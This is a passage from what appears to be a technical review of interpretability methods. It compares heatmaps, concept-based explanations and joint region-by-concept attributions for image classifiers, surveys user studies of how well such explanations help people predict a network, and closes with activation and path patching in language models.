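Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, blame the training data. In the bird dataset, every bird of a species has the same concept labels, even if its tail is outside the picture. They generated images of three playing cards and treated each card as a concept. When the cards varied freely, the network's heatmaps for a card fell mainly on that card, which typically received 70 to 80 per cent of the positive relevance. They then trained networks on a few fixed hands, in which the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together. These networks predicted the concepts with 99.99 per cent accuracy, but most of their heatmaps did not single out the correct card. The four of clubs, which appeared in more than one hand, was an exception.

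The heatmap method was the same for both kinds of training data, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Raman and colleagues' results support this, since predictions became more consistent when the training images contained more combinations of concepts.

However, an entanglement that comes from the data is still a real property of the network. If a network has learned to infer tail colour from the head, the label "tail colour" misdescribes that prediction. Retraining on more varied birds would produce a better network, but it would not make the explanation of the old one correct. Someone who wants to understand an existing network needs to know whether the entanglement is in the network or only in the method used to examine it.

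Editing the image can show whether the fault is in the concept predictor or the heatmap. A researcher could change a black-tailed bird's tail to white and leave everything else unchanged. If the network still predicts a black tail, the fault is in the predictor.

Concept vectors need a different test because the example pictures can themselves entangle concepts. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on images in which only triangles could be red. The concept "red" then had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", whose definition doesn't mention colour. They call the score misleading because the network classified every striped triangle correctly, but a network could do that and still use colour. Everything red in those images was a triangle, so the network could have treated red as extra evidence for a triangle. Comparing its output for "striped triangles" on a striped red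 square and a striped blue square would help to decide. A higher output for the red square would mean that the sensitivity to red is real.

The researcher could also keep the network fixed and relearn the vector for "red" from shapes of every kind. If the new vector picks out red things whatever their shape, the network has separate codes for colour and shape, and the problem came from the earlier example pictures. The researcher can test location the same way, by learning "striped" from stripes on the left and testing it on stripes on the right. A failure would be harder to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that when a sparse autoencoder doesn't find a clean feature, the network may still have one, since the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, the wrong number of features or unsuitable data.

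## Methods that report location and concept together

A heatmap can score the importance of the Northern Flicker's head, and a concept-based method can score the importance of red and stripes, but the two results together don't show whether the red on the head mattered. That requires a separate score for each combination of region and concept.

### One table, two sets of totals

Let *J*(*r*, *k*) be the contribution of concept *k* in region *r* to a class score. A table of these numbers is a joint attribution. Adding up each region's entries gives a heatmap, and adding up each concept's entries gives the importance of the concepts:

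heatmap(*r*) = Σ_k *J*(*r*, *k*), and importance(*k*) = Σ_r *J*(*r*, *k*).

Suppose a bird has red patches and stripes on both its head and its wing. Two networks give it the same label with a score of 8.

| | Network 1: red | Network 1: stripes | Network 2: red | Network 2: stripes | Total in either network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Wing | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

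The two networks have the same heatmaps and concept importance, but painting over the red on the head would halve the first network's score and leave the second's unchanged. Therefore, even a complete "where" answer and a complete "what" answer together do not determine which feature the network used at which location.

Larger tables leave more entries undetermined. A table with *R* regions and *K* concepts has *RK* entries, but its row and column totals give only *R* + *K* − 1 independent constraints on them. A 7-by-7 grid with 25 concepts has 1,225 entries and 73 constraints. The totals determine every entry only in special cases. For example, if no contribution is negative and the head accounts for the whole heatmap, every concept must have acted at the head.

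The earlier Grad-CAM example contained a joint table, with a row for each channel, until the last step added the rows together.

### When contributions do not add up

Both formulas assume that the class score is a sum of separate contributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a simple case in which it isn't:

*f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂, with *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1.

Let *x*₁ stand for red on the head and *x*₂ for stripes on the wing, and suppose the network responds only to the combination. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients assigns ½ to each. If the baseline already has red on the head, the method assigns 0 to the red and 1 to the stripes. Both results are calculated correctly, but each measures the change from a different baseline.

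A second network, with the score (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2, also gets shares of ½ and ½ with the baseline of zeros. Removing the red lowers this network's score from 1 to ½, but lowers the first network's score to 0. A method can always divide a score into shares that add up, but a share doesn't necessarily equal how much the score would drop without that feature.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes a way to measure the problem. The researcher keeps random subsets of a sparse autoencoder's features, records how the network behaves with each subset, and fits the sum of individual feature effects that best predicts this behavior. The measure is the fraction of the variance in behavior that the sum does not explain. In the product example, if each feature has an even chance of being kept, individual effects leave one third of the variance unexplained. The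 same test could show how far to trust a joint table for a particular image.

### Concept Relevance Propagation

Achtibat and colleagues fill in the table by modifying layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class score back through the network in shares. At a chosen layer, they set the relevance of every channel except one to zero, then continue back to the pixels as usual. The share that unit *i* receives from unit *j* becomes

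*R*_i←j = *δ*_j × (share under the ordinary rule),

where *δ*_j is 1 if *j* belongs to the chosen channel and 0 if it doesn't. The result is a conditional heatmap for that channel. Because the method conserves relevance, the pixel values add up to the channel's share of the class score. Adding up only the pixels on the head gives the table's entry for the head and that channel, and adding together the conditional heatmaps for every channel in the layer restores the ordinary heatmap.

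For the Northern Flicker, the ordinary heatmap was highest on the head, and the conditional heatmaps for the "red spot" and "black eyes" channels also highlighted it. But the most relevant feature for the prediction was a dotted texture, and the two channels for dots mostly covered the upper body. Combining the most important region with the most important concept would have wrongly suggested that the network relied on dots on the head. The table also revealed an easily missed use of red in part of the tail, where the feathers have a red stripe and the "red spot" channel ranked second.

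Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that conditional heatmaps and channel scores "do not provide the full answer" to what a channel encodes. A conditional heatmap combines two kinds of localization, one in the input and one in the network. Identification comes from reference images, like the ones that showed fur in the earlier example.

To interpret a channel, researchers usually choose the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the images in which the channel is most relevant to a given class, measured either in total or at its highest point. The two methods gave different results for the class "safe", where a heatmap had highlighted a watermark across the picture. The images with the highest activation suggested that the channels involved detect white strokes, while those with the highest relevance showed that the network used them to detect written characters.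 One of these channels also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so a single name for it would hide how its use depends on the class.

Four other channels respond to buttons, and in part to the same places in an image. The two channels for round buttons support the label "remote control", and one for keyboard layouts counts against it. For "laptop", the pattern is nearly the reverse. The fourth channel contributes little to either label but is highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard". Maps of where these channels are active would suggest that they are duplicates.

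The method's usefulness depends on how well each column matches a single concept. Achtibat and colleagues assume for simplicity that each channel represents one concept, though they accept that a concept may be spread over several channels. If one channel responds to both red and stripes, the contributions of both fall in the same column, and no conditional heatmap for that channel can separate them.

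### CRAFT

CRAFT avoids this assumption by finding its own directions in the activations. Fel, Picard and colleagues start with images that the network assigned to one class, including misclassified ones, because they want to explain the network rather than the human labels. They crop the images, average the activations within each crop, and apply non-negative matrix factorization to the results, which gives a set of concept directions and the amount of each concept in every crop. If a concept seems to mix several things, they take the 10 per cent of crops with the most of it and factorize those crops' activations in an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts.

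To estimate a concept's importance, they multiply the concept amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the network. The total Sobol index of a concept is

*S*_i = (average variance of the output when only concept *i* varies) / (variance of the output when all concepts vary).

The index averages over the settings of the other concepts, so it includes interactions with them. Fel, Picard and colleagues deleted concepts in order of importance and found that the class score fell faster when concepts were ranked by this index than when the ranking was based on TCAV.

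Sobol indices are good for ranking but cannot serve as the totals of a joint table. Suppose the score is a plain sum in which one concept contributes 4 and another −2. The indices are proportional to the squares, 16 and 4, so they are 0.8 and 0.2, and the minus sign is lost. If the score is the product of two concepts with equal amounts, each has an index of 4/7, and they add up to more than 1. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) notes more generally that Sobol indices can detect interactions but are not directly attributions.

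CRAFT locates concepts in a separate calculation. For a new image with activations *a*, it looks for the non-negative amounts *u* that best reproduce *a* from the concept directions. A heatmap method needs to know how *u* changes when *a* changes, but *u* comes from a search and has no simple formula. Fel, Picard and colleagues therefore use implicit differentiation, which relies on the condition that holds at the end of the search. With a single concept direction *w*, the condition is

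*w* · (*uw* − *a*) = 0, which gives ∂*u*/∂*a* = *w* / (*w* · *w*).

If the direction for fur is (0, 1, 3), then *w* · *w* is 10 and the derivatives are 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Raising the third activation by 1 raises the amount of fur by 0.3. Combining these derivatives with the network's gradients extends the calculation back to the pixels, so almost any heatmap method can explain the amount of a concept instead of a class score.

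In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two concepts CRAFT found most influential were "dirt" and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow, and its maps showed where each was in the picture. This is more informative than a heatmap alone, and CRAFT also helped people predict a network's answers in two of three tests. But the map for "dirt" shows which pixels made the network detect dirt, and it would be the same for any class. To turn it into entries in a joint table, a researcher has to assume that a given amount of dirt affects the score equally wherever it is. That is true if the network averages over positions and then adds up the channels, as ResNet-50 does at the end, but it may not be in earlier layers.

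### Concept importance as attribution

In the *Holistic Approach* paper, Fel, Boutin and colleagues argue that scoring concepts is the same kind of calculation as scoring pixels. They divide the network at a layer and let *g* be the part that turns that layer's activations into a class score. Concept extraction replaces the activations with *uV*ᵀ, the amounts of the concepts multiplied by their directions. The class score is then

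*y* = *g*(*uV*ᵀ),

a function of the amounts *u*. Any method that scores the inputs of a function can score these amounts. The derivative of *y* with respect to one amount is TCAV's directional derivative, and random masks on the amounts give CRAFT's Sobol index. Moving the amounts along a straight line from a baseline gives a concept version of Integrated Gradients. Fel, Boutin and colleagues derived seven new ways to score concepts from existing heatmap methods.

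The two bird networks show that "where" and "what" remain separate questions even when the same calculation is applied to regions and to concepts, because the two sets of totals it produces do not determine the entries in the table. The shared calculation does weaken the usual pairing of heatmaps with "where" and concept-based methods with "what", since an importance score for a concept, like one for a channel, is a form of localization in the network. The identification comes from extracting the concept and naming it.

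The parallel also means that concept scores have the same weaknesses as heatmaps, including dependence on a baseline. The penultimate layer of many classifiers is a partial exception. The class score there is a weighted sum of the activations, so each concept makes a definite contribution. Suppose an image contains 1 unit of one concept, which adds 3 to the score per unit, and 4 units of another, which adds 1 per unit. The contributions are 3 and 4, so removing the second concept would lower the score more, but the gradient ranks the first higher because it ignores the amounts. Fel, Boutin and colleagues prove that four methods, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion, always give the best possible ranking in this layer by three standard tests. The impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues do not apply here, because they require a more flexible model than a weighted sum.

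However, the proof covers only the last step, from concepts to class score. Linking the pixels to the concepts still means tracing through all the earlier layers, which brings back the usual difficulties of heatmaps. Choosing an earlier layer leaves fewer layers to trace through but makes importance harder to estimate. In ResNet-50, importance scores were more accurate in layers closer to the output. A researcher who wants both answers from one layer therefore has to accept less reliability in one of them.

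Unlike TCAV scores, these scores can also describe single images. The texture of the peel was the most important concept in about 90 per cent of lemon images. The same texture led the network to label an orange "lemon". When "pile of round, yellow objects" was the most important concept, the label was right only 40 per cent of the time.

### Later methods for ordinary networks

Ahn, Kim and Kim (2024), in *WWW*, add "why" to the two questions. To answer "what", they name each neuron by comparing the images that activate it most with a list of words, using CLIP, the image-and-text model behind CLIP-Dissect. For "where", they estimate each neuron's contribution from its activation *a* and the class score *f*,

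contribution = |*a* × ∂*f*/∂*a*|,

and add together the activation maps of the most important neurons, weighted by these contributions. For "why", they compare the neurons that matter for this image with those that usually matter for the predicted class, and treat a mismatch as a sign that the prediction may be unreliable. The comparison is useful, but it uses the same contributions as the heatmap and no new kind of evidence about the network. The absolute value also hides direction, so stripes that counted against a label would get the same weight as stripes that counted for it.

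*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) starts from a concept the user chooses, as TCAV does. It averages the concept vector over positions, which removes any location information the example pictures introduced, and uses the result to map where the concept appears. To score the concept's importance, it applies Integrated Gradients to the layer's activations and counts the contributions from channels and positions that match the concept. Two concepts in the same place can therefore have very different scores. The scores are useful for individual concepts, but De Santis and colleagues warn against adding them together because concepts overlap. For example, a car's wheel would count once as "wheel" and again as part of "car".

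The totals are also a problem in *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), a newer method that finds its concepts automatically. It uses a language model to propose attributes such as "yellow beak" and a segmentation model to find them in images. It then makes an importance map for each concept by multiplying a map of the concept's presence by the relevance of the matching channels. The final heatmap is the sum of these maps, each weighted by the relative drop in the class probability when the method blanks out the regions containing the concept. The class-level score for a concept adds up the same maps without the weights. The heatmap and the concept scores are therefore totals of two different tables, and a concept with a weight of zero could score high while being absent from the heatmap. Blanking a region also removes every other concept in it, so the weights cannot distinguish the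 colour of an eye from its shape.

Even so, the concepts improved the heatmaps. In an insertion test, which reveals the most important pixels first and measures how quickly the network's confidence rises, Grad-CAM scored 54.9 on its own and 58.7 when Elisha and colleagues combined it with their concept maps. They offer these local explanations only for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, they provide scores for whole classes and leave location as an open problem.

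### A network built to add up

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, change the network so that the table adds up exactly. Each of its layers multiplies the input by weights that depend on that input, and adds no constant. For any one image, the whole network therefore reduces to a single weighted sum. They place a sparse autoencoder between two layers and make the prediction depend entirely on its concepts. If *u*_pk is the activation of concept *k* at position *p*, then

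class score = Σ_k Σ_p *w*_pk *u*_pk.

Each term is one entry in a joint table. The activation of each concept is in turn an exact sum of pixel contributions. In one picture, the concept "yellow" contributed 4.3 per cent of the score for "school bus". The autoencoder reduced accuracy by less than 3 per cent, and the design worked for convolutional networks and vision transformers.

The shared concepts help explain errors. When a network mistook basketball for volleyball, the ordinary heatmap did not make the reason clear, but the joint scores showed that concepts such as the ball and the players' jerseys had contributed to both labels. Deleting concepts in order of contribution lowered the class score faster than deleting them in the order given by Sobol indices or gradients.

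An exact sum still doesn't mean that the concepts act independently, because the weights change with the image. The product from before can also be written as

*x*₁ × *x*₂ = (*x*₂/2) × *x*₁ + (*x*₁/2) × *x*₂.

With both features present, each contributes exactly ½. Removing *x*₁ also reduces the weight of *x*₂ to zero, so the score falls by 1. The table in FaCT accurately shows how the network computed one score, but it is less reliable for predicting what would happen if the image changed. FaCT also explains only networks built this way, so it can't be used on an ordinary classifier that is already deployed.

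### Where a concept is active and where its evidence lies

A joint table needs a definition of "region", which could mean either the position in a layer where the concept is active or the part of the image that caused the activity. These usually lie close together in a convolutional network, but they can be far apart in a transformer because attention can carry information across the whole image.

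Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, compared where features are active in a CLIP vision transformer with which parts of the image cause that activity. A feature they called "Despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor. Tracing its activation back to the image led to some spilled pills, and the feature was active only if the picture also showed a frowning face. To check the tracing, they started from a blank image and inserted patches in order of importance. Patches chosen by tracing restored the features' activity better than patches chosen because the features were active there.

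They also inspected the first 100 features in each layer. Mismatches between activity and evidence were rare in the early layers and reached about 14 per cent in layer 22. The judgements were subjective, and most features matched their evidence. But researchers tend to look for meaningful concepts in late layers. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, extract concepts from each patch in CLIP's final layer, so every concept comes with a heatmap of its activity. Such a heatmap is convenient, but it isn't by itself evidence that the highlighted patches caused the activity.

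### Location as a clue to identity

Localization and identification can inform each other even though they are separate questions. Wittenmayer and colleagues use location to work out how concepts are related. They treat concept A as the parent of concept B if A is nearly always active in the image patches where B is active, so "turtle" can be the parent of "turtle shell". If they compared whole images, "field" might become the parent of "cow", since cows often stand in fields, but the two seldom occupy the same patch.

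*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) builds spatial structure into the search for concepts. With one common type of sparse autoencoder, this raised the features' score for detecting known classes from 57.5 to 65.4. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) tests whether location helps with naming, using outlines of 40 object parts whose names are known. Naming with the outlines was more accurate than CLIP-Dissect, which ignores location and can mistake a part, such as a car's side mirror, for the whole object.

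Some concepts, such as "wing colour", include a location in their definition. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) measures whether a concept's strongest activation falls near the matching body part in photographs of birds. Training with labels for individual images improved the results, but for tails and legs the activation was close enough less than 9 per cent of the time. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) addresses the problem by training networks with annotated regions that mark where the evidence for each concept should be. A researcher cannot confirm that a network has learned a concept of this kind without checking where it activates.

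## What happens when people are given locations, concepts or both

Locations and concepts can answer separate questions about a network, but a person reading an explanation can sometimes infer one from the other. Someone who sees a heatmap highlight a patch of snow can guess that the network responded to snow, and someone who learns that "snow" was the important concept can find it in the picture. The inference is harder in other cases. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), an interview study about explanations for bird identification, one participant said of a highlighted region, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" Participants mostly liked concept-based explanations, although some found them overwhelming. But people can like an explanation without understanding the network any better, so a more direct test is whether they can predict what the network will do.

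### Learning to predict a network

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran this test on heatmaps with 1,150 people recruited online. Each participant worked on one task with one type of explanation. They studied five images, each with the network's label and, in most groups, a heatmap, then predicted the network's labels for seven new images without heatmaps. Everyone went through this cycle three times. The researchers withheld the heatmaps during the test because a heatmap can reveal the label, which would let people score well without learning how the network works.

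Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw heatmaps from different methods and one saw no explanation. A control group saw maps of the eye-catching parts of each picture, computed without the network. The measure of success was

utility = average accuracy with the explanation / average accuracy with no explanation.

In one task, a network trained on biased pictures told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. People predicted the network's answers with an average accuracy of 61.6 per cent without an explanation and 82.5 per cent with Grad-CAM, which gave Grad-CAM a utility of 82.5/61.6, or 1.34. Another task used leaves from two plant families that people could not tell apart by shape, so only finer cues, such as veins and edges, could help. The last task used kit foxes and red foxes, two species that a ResNet-50 network often confused. The network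 was wrong about half of the images in the husky and fox tasks, so someone who always named the animal correctly would score about 50 per cent.

Three methods gave a significant benefit on the husky task: Grad-CAM, occlusion (1.22) and SmoothGrad (1.20), which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best on leaves, at 1.13, although the plain gradient was among the worst on huskies, at 1.06. Colin and colleagues suggest that the plain gradient's speckled maps suit fine details such as veins but break up a large region such as a snowy background. For the foxes, utility ranged from 0.90 to 1.00, so no heatmap helped.

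### The missing "what"

Colin and colleagues first checked whether the fox heatmaps described the network less accurately. They deleted the pixels each method ranked highest and measured how far the class score fell, but the results showed no pattern that would explain the failure. The fox heatmaps were also no more complicated than the others, judging by how well they compressed as image files.

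Their main hypothesis is that people lacked the "what". Knowing that a network uses a fox's ears doesn't tell people whether it responds to their pointed shape, their narrowness or some other feature. This missing information matters a great deal when the highlighted regions of both classes show a fox's ear, but little when they look obviously different, as snow and grass do.

To test this, they cut out the patches that each method highlighted and measured how similar the patches from the two classes would look to a person. The scores, where higher means more alike, were 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves and 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. Across all methods and tasks, heatmaps were less useful when the patches were more alike. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may stop being useful beyond some level of similarity.

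One of their own results counts against such a threshold. On leaves, the patches highlighted by Integrated Gradients scored 0.411, slightly above every fox score, yet the method helped people significantly (1.11). Similar patches can also indicate a wrong location. In the husky task, the patches from both classes show fur if the heatmap falls on the animals, but snow and grass if it falls on the background. The methods with the least similar patches on that task were also the most useful, as one would expect if they had simply found the background more often.

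### Adding concepts to the same tasks

If people failed the fox task because they weren't told what the model had detected, telling them should remove the failure. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues repeated the three tasks with concept-based explanations. One group saw only the concepts, as sets of image crops, and another also saw maps of where each concept was. A third group saw concepts from ACE, an earlier method that clusters image segments. Fel and colleagues took the comparison scores for heatmaps and for no explanation from the original experiment.

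| Utility of the explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Best heatmap for the task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE concepts | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT concepts alone | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT concepts with locations | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On the fox task, people who saw CRAFT's concepts without locations were right 52.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for people who saw no explanation.

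The table contains no double dissociation either, since heatmaps and concepts both help with huskies and leaves, and neither helps with foxes. On leaves, accuracy is 0.4 percentage points higher with the best heatmap than with concepts, a difference far too small to count. A single factor could produce this pattern, such as how easily a person can spot the network's rule once something draws attention to it.

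CRAFT used Grad-CAM to draw its concept maps, so the husky scores allow an approximate comparison of locations, concepts, both and neither. Locations alone raised the utility score by 0.34, and concepts alone raised it by 0.38. If these gains were independent, people who saw both would have scored 1.72, but they scored 1.53. Part of the shortfall is a ceiling effect, since perfect accuracy would give only 1.62. The rest may be overlap, because a heatmap on a snowy background and a crop of snow can reveal the same rule. Adding locations to the concepts still raised accuracy from 85 to 94 per cent.

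### Why the concepts may have failed on foxes

The concepts may have been poor. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some of CRAFT's concepts are hard to define and may encourage people to see what they expect. In a separate experiment on the concepts' coherence, they showed people five crops, one from a different concept. People without a background in machine learning found the odd one out 61 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The concepts are therefore meaningful in general, but they may not have captured what the network uses to tell two similar foxes apart. If they didn't, the fox task did not test the hypothesis.

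The groups were also small, with 22 to 32 people in each, which is a reason to ignore small differences in the table. But it is a weak defence of the missing-"what" hypothesis, because a large benefit from concepts would probably have shown up even in groups this small. If individual scores on the fox task have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, then with about 30 people in the group without explanations and 26 in the group with concepts alone, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of concepts would run from 15 points worse to 1 point better.

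Prior knowledge is a more serious problem, because crops of ears and fur may have led people to name the animal they recognised instead of predicting the network's mistakes. Anyone who did this would score 50 per cent by design, which is close to what participants achieved. And with only one pair of species, nobody can tell whether the result comes from the kind of explanation or from something peculiar to foxes.

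The task may also require information that neither locations nor concepts provide. Suppose a sandy background adds 3 to the score for "kit fox" and dark legs add 2 to the score for "red fox". A person who knows both concepts and where they are still cannot predict the label for a picture that contains both, because the label depends on how much each concept adds. Predicting a network's errors often means judging such conflicts.

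### A new run with different results

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 465 people, using otters and beavers instead of leaves. It compared ACE, CRAFT and its own method, which selects a few features in the network's last layer that are enough to reproduce the network's prediction. For each feature, the method searches for a region of the image that switches the feature off when blurred. Participants saw the results of all three methods as boxes drawn on the images.

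| Utility of the explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

CRAFT's users had the highest accuracy on huskies in the original experiment (94 per cent) and the lowest in this one (61 per cent). The boxes may have made CRAFT's concepts harder to read, but Geng and colleagues also used adapted sets of images and recruited people through a different website, so the cause is unclear. The strongest result in favour of concepts in the earlier table may therefore depend on how the researchers presented those concepts.

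Again, no method helped people with the fox task, but the task had changed. People without explanations were right about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent in the original. With a baseline that high, utility cannot exceed about 1.17. If the network had still misclassified half of the images, people who merely named the animals would have scored 50 per cent, so this version probably used an easier mix of images.

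Geng and colleagues also criticise the statistics in the earlier papers. Many participants score close to 100 per cent, so the scores are skewed, but the standard tests in those papers assume a bell curve. Using rank-based tests, Geng and colleagues found that VisionLogic was significantly better than every other condition on huskies, and better than ACE and CRAFT on otters and beavers. But their experiment had no group that saw ordinary heatmaps, so it compares ways of presenting concepts and can't show whether concepts help more than locations.

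### Detecting a black border

In the Concept Relevance Propagation paper, Achtibat and colleagues gave people a narrower question with a known answer. They trained two networks, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations for images with the border and had to decide whether the border had affected the prediction. Five groups of 25 people each saw explanations from a different method. These are the percentages of correct answers for three of the methods.

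| Explanation | Border affected the prediction | Border had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation | 89.1 | 72.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 52.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7 | 49.7 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in each column. Concept Relevance Propagation was significantly more accurate overall than all four heatmap methods.

People who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps blamed the border nearly half the time when it had no effect, even though a border is always in the same place and so seems ideal for a heatmap to show. Example images that all have dark edges may be easier to interpret than a faint highlight at the margin. But the Concept Relevance Propagation group saw both example images and a separate map for each concept, and no group saw the examples without the maps. The study is good evidence that the combination is better than a single heatmap, but it can't show which part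 helped. Achtibat and colleagues also caution that the participants knew about the border in advance, so the results may not extend to problems nobody suspects.

People's impressions were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped them. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at about 77 per cent, although they did little better than guessing. Concept Relevance Propagation received the lowest ratings for clarity.

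### Studies from 2025 and 2026

In their FaCT study, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues kept the concepts the same and varied whether people were shown their locations. Thirty-eight volunteers rated how interpretable concepts were on a five-point scale. For each concept, some people saw only the images that activated it most, and others also saw which pixels were responsible. Showing the responsible pixels raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average. The rating of one concept, an upward-facing curve, rose by 2.5 points, presumably because a small curve is hard to find in ten photographs with nothing else in common.

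This suggests that location can help people identify a concept. The size of the effect is less certain, because the published comparison covers concepts whose ratings averaged 2.5 or less without maps. If researchers select concepts for their low ratings, a second group's ratings will tend to be higher by chance alone. As the border study showed, a high rating also doesn't mean a person has understood the network.

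The user study for ConEx, a method that combines concepts with heatmaps, measured recognition instead. Elisha and colleagues showed 58 people an image with one concept highlighted and asked them to pick the matching concept from five candidates. Participants also described the concepts in a word or two, so that the researchers could check whether the descriptions agreed. This tests whether people agree on what a concept is, but they could agree without being able to predict anything about the network.

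*From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) studied what experts do when they can also change the network. Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers investigated errors made by the image-and-text model CLIP. They saw a ranked list of named components with example images, and later got controls to weaken or strengthen each component. In one task, text written across a picture misled the model. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards lower-status work. Seven participants identified the text problem and all eight identified the gender bias. With the controls, all eight corrected both errors, sometimes without having identified the cause.

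Most of these experts based their trust on how the model responded to their changes, not only on whether an explanation seemed plausible. That fits the possibility that people need more than a location and a concept to predict failures. However, everyone received the controls second, after practicing on the same cases, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. None of these three studies compared people who saw only locations with people who saw only concepts.

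### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would give separate groups of people locations, concepts, both or neither, on tasks that require a particular kind of information. Colin and colleagues describe a related experiment by Leon Sixt and colleagues, who used generated images so that they knew which attributes biased the network. Neither concept explanations nor altered versions of the image helped people find those attributes, and the experiment did not include heatmaps.

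Suppose a network labels generated images of birds, which can have red patches and stripes on both the head and the wing, and the label depends only on red on the head. In the images that participants study, all four markings appear together or not at all. The labels then fit four rules equally well: red on the head, red on the wing, stripes on the head and stripes on the wing. Participants can learn which rule is right only from the explanation. In the test images, the markings no longer always appear together, so anyone without the necessary information has to guess. The expected percentages of correct predictions are as follows.

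| Markings in the test images | Neither | Location: "head" | Concept: "red" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and stripes, both on the head or both on the wing | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Only red or only stripes, on head and wing | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Red on one part and stripes on the other | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A crossover between the first two rows would be the double dissociation that the existing studies lack. If people given only concepts did well in the first row, they must have learned the location another way, perhaps from a crop that showed part of the head. The researchers would therefore have to show red patches without any body part. They would also have to train the network on images in which the four markings vary independently, and confirm that the network follows the intended rule.

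The same images could show whether people need a joint attribution. If a second network responded to red on the head and stripes on the wing, only participants who saw a map for each concept could tell which feature belonged to which part.

Such an experiment would be affordable. A common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is

*n* ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference to detect)².

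With a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 36 people per group, and a 5-point difference takes 144. Colin and colleagues spent about $50 to test one method on one task with 30 people.

Some researchers now use language models in place of people. *ConSim* (2025), for example, uses them to predict a network's answers from concept-based explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulated users can bypass the explanations. A language model that already knows how classifiers tend to label text or animals may predict the answers without using the concepts, much as people can rely on what they know about foxes. Prior knowledge would not help a person or a language model with the generated birds, because nothing outside the explanation favours one of the four rules.

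## Finding which components matter and finding what they compute

In research on language models, "where" usually means where in the network, not where in the input. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) defines localization as finding which parts of a network matter for a chosen behaviour, leaving aside what those parts compute. A part may be a neuron, an attention head (one of several units in a transformer layer that each perform attention separately), or a whole layer.

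### Patching a component

The basic tool is activation patching. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, illustrate it with two sentence openings. "The keys on the cabinet" calls for a plural verb such as "are", and "The key on the cabinet" calls for "is". A researcher runs the model on both openings and saves its activations for the singular one. The researcher then runs the plural opening again, overwrites one component's activation with the saved value, and lets the rest of the computation continue. The importance of the component is

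effect = score before patching − score after patching.

Suppose the model's preference for "are" over "is" scores 4 for the plural opening and −2 for the singular one. If patching one attention head lowers the score from 4 to 1, the effect is 3, half the total difference of 6. The head clearly matters, but an effect of 3 doesn't show whether it detects that a noun is plural, carries that information to the position of the verb, or directly lowers the score of "is".

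Patching disrupts a network less than deletion, which is the counterpart of the lesions in monkeys. Setting an activation to zero can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and that alone may hurt performance. Patching at least uses an activation that the component actually produces. A small effect is still ambiguous, because if two heads carry the same information and either is enough, patching one of them changes nothing.

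Path patching tests a single route through the network. Suppose a network has two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, and each adds its output to its input, as transformer layers do. The output is

*y* = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*.

The input *x* appears four times, once for each path to the output. To test whether the second layer uses the output of the first, the researcher replaces only the *x* that passes through both layers with a different input, *x*′:

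*y*′ = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*′) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*.

If *y*′ stays close to *y* over many pairs of inputs, the path is unimportant for inputs of that kind.

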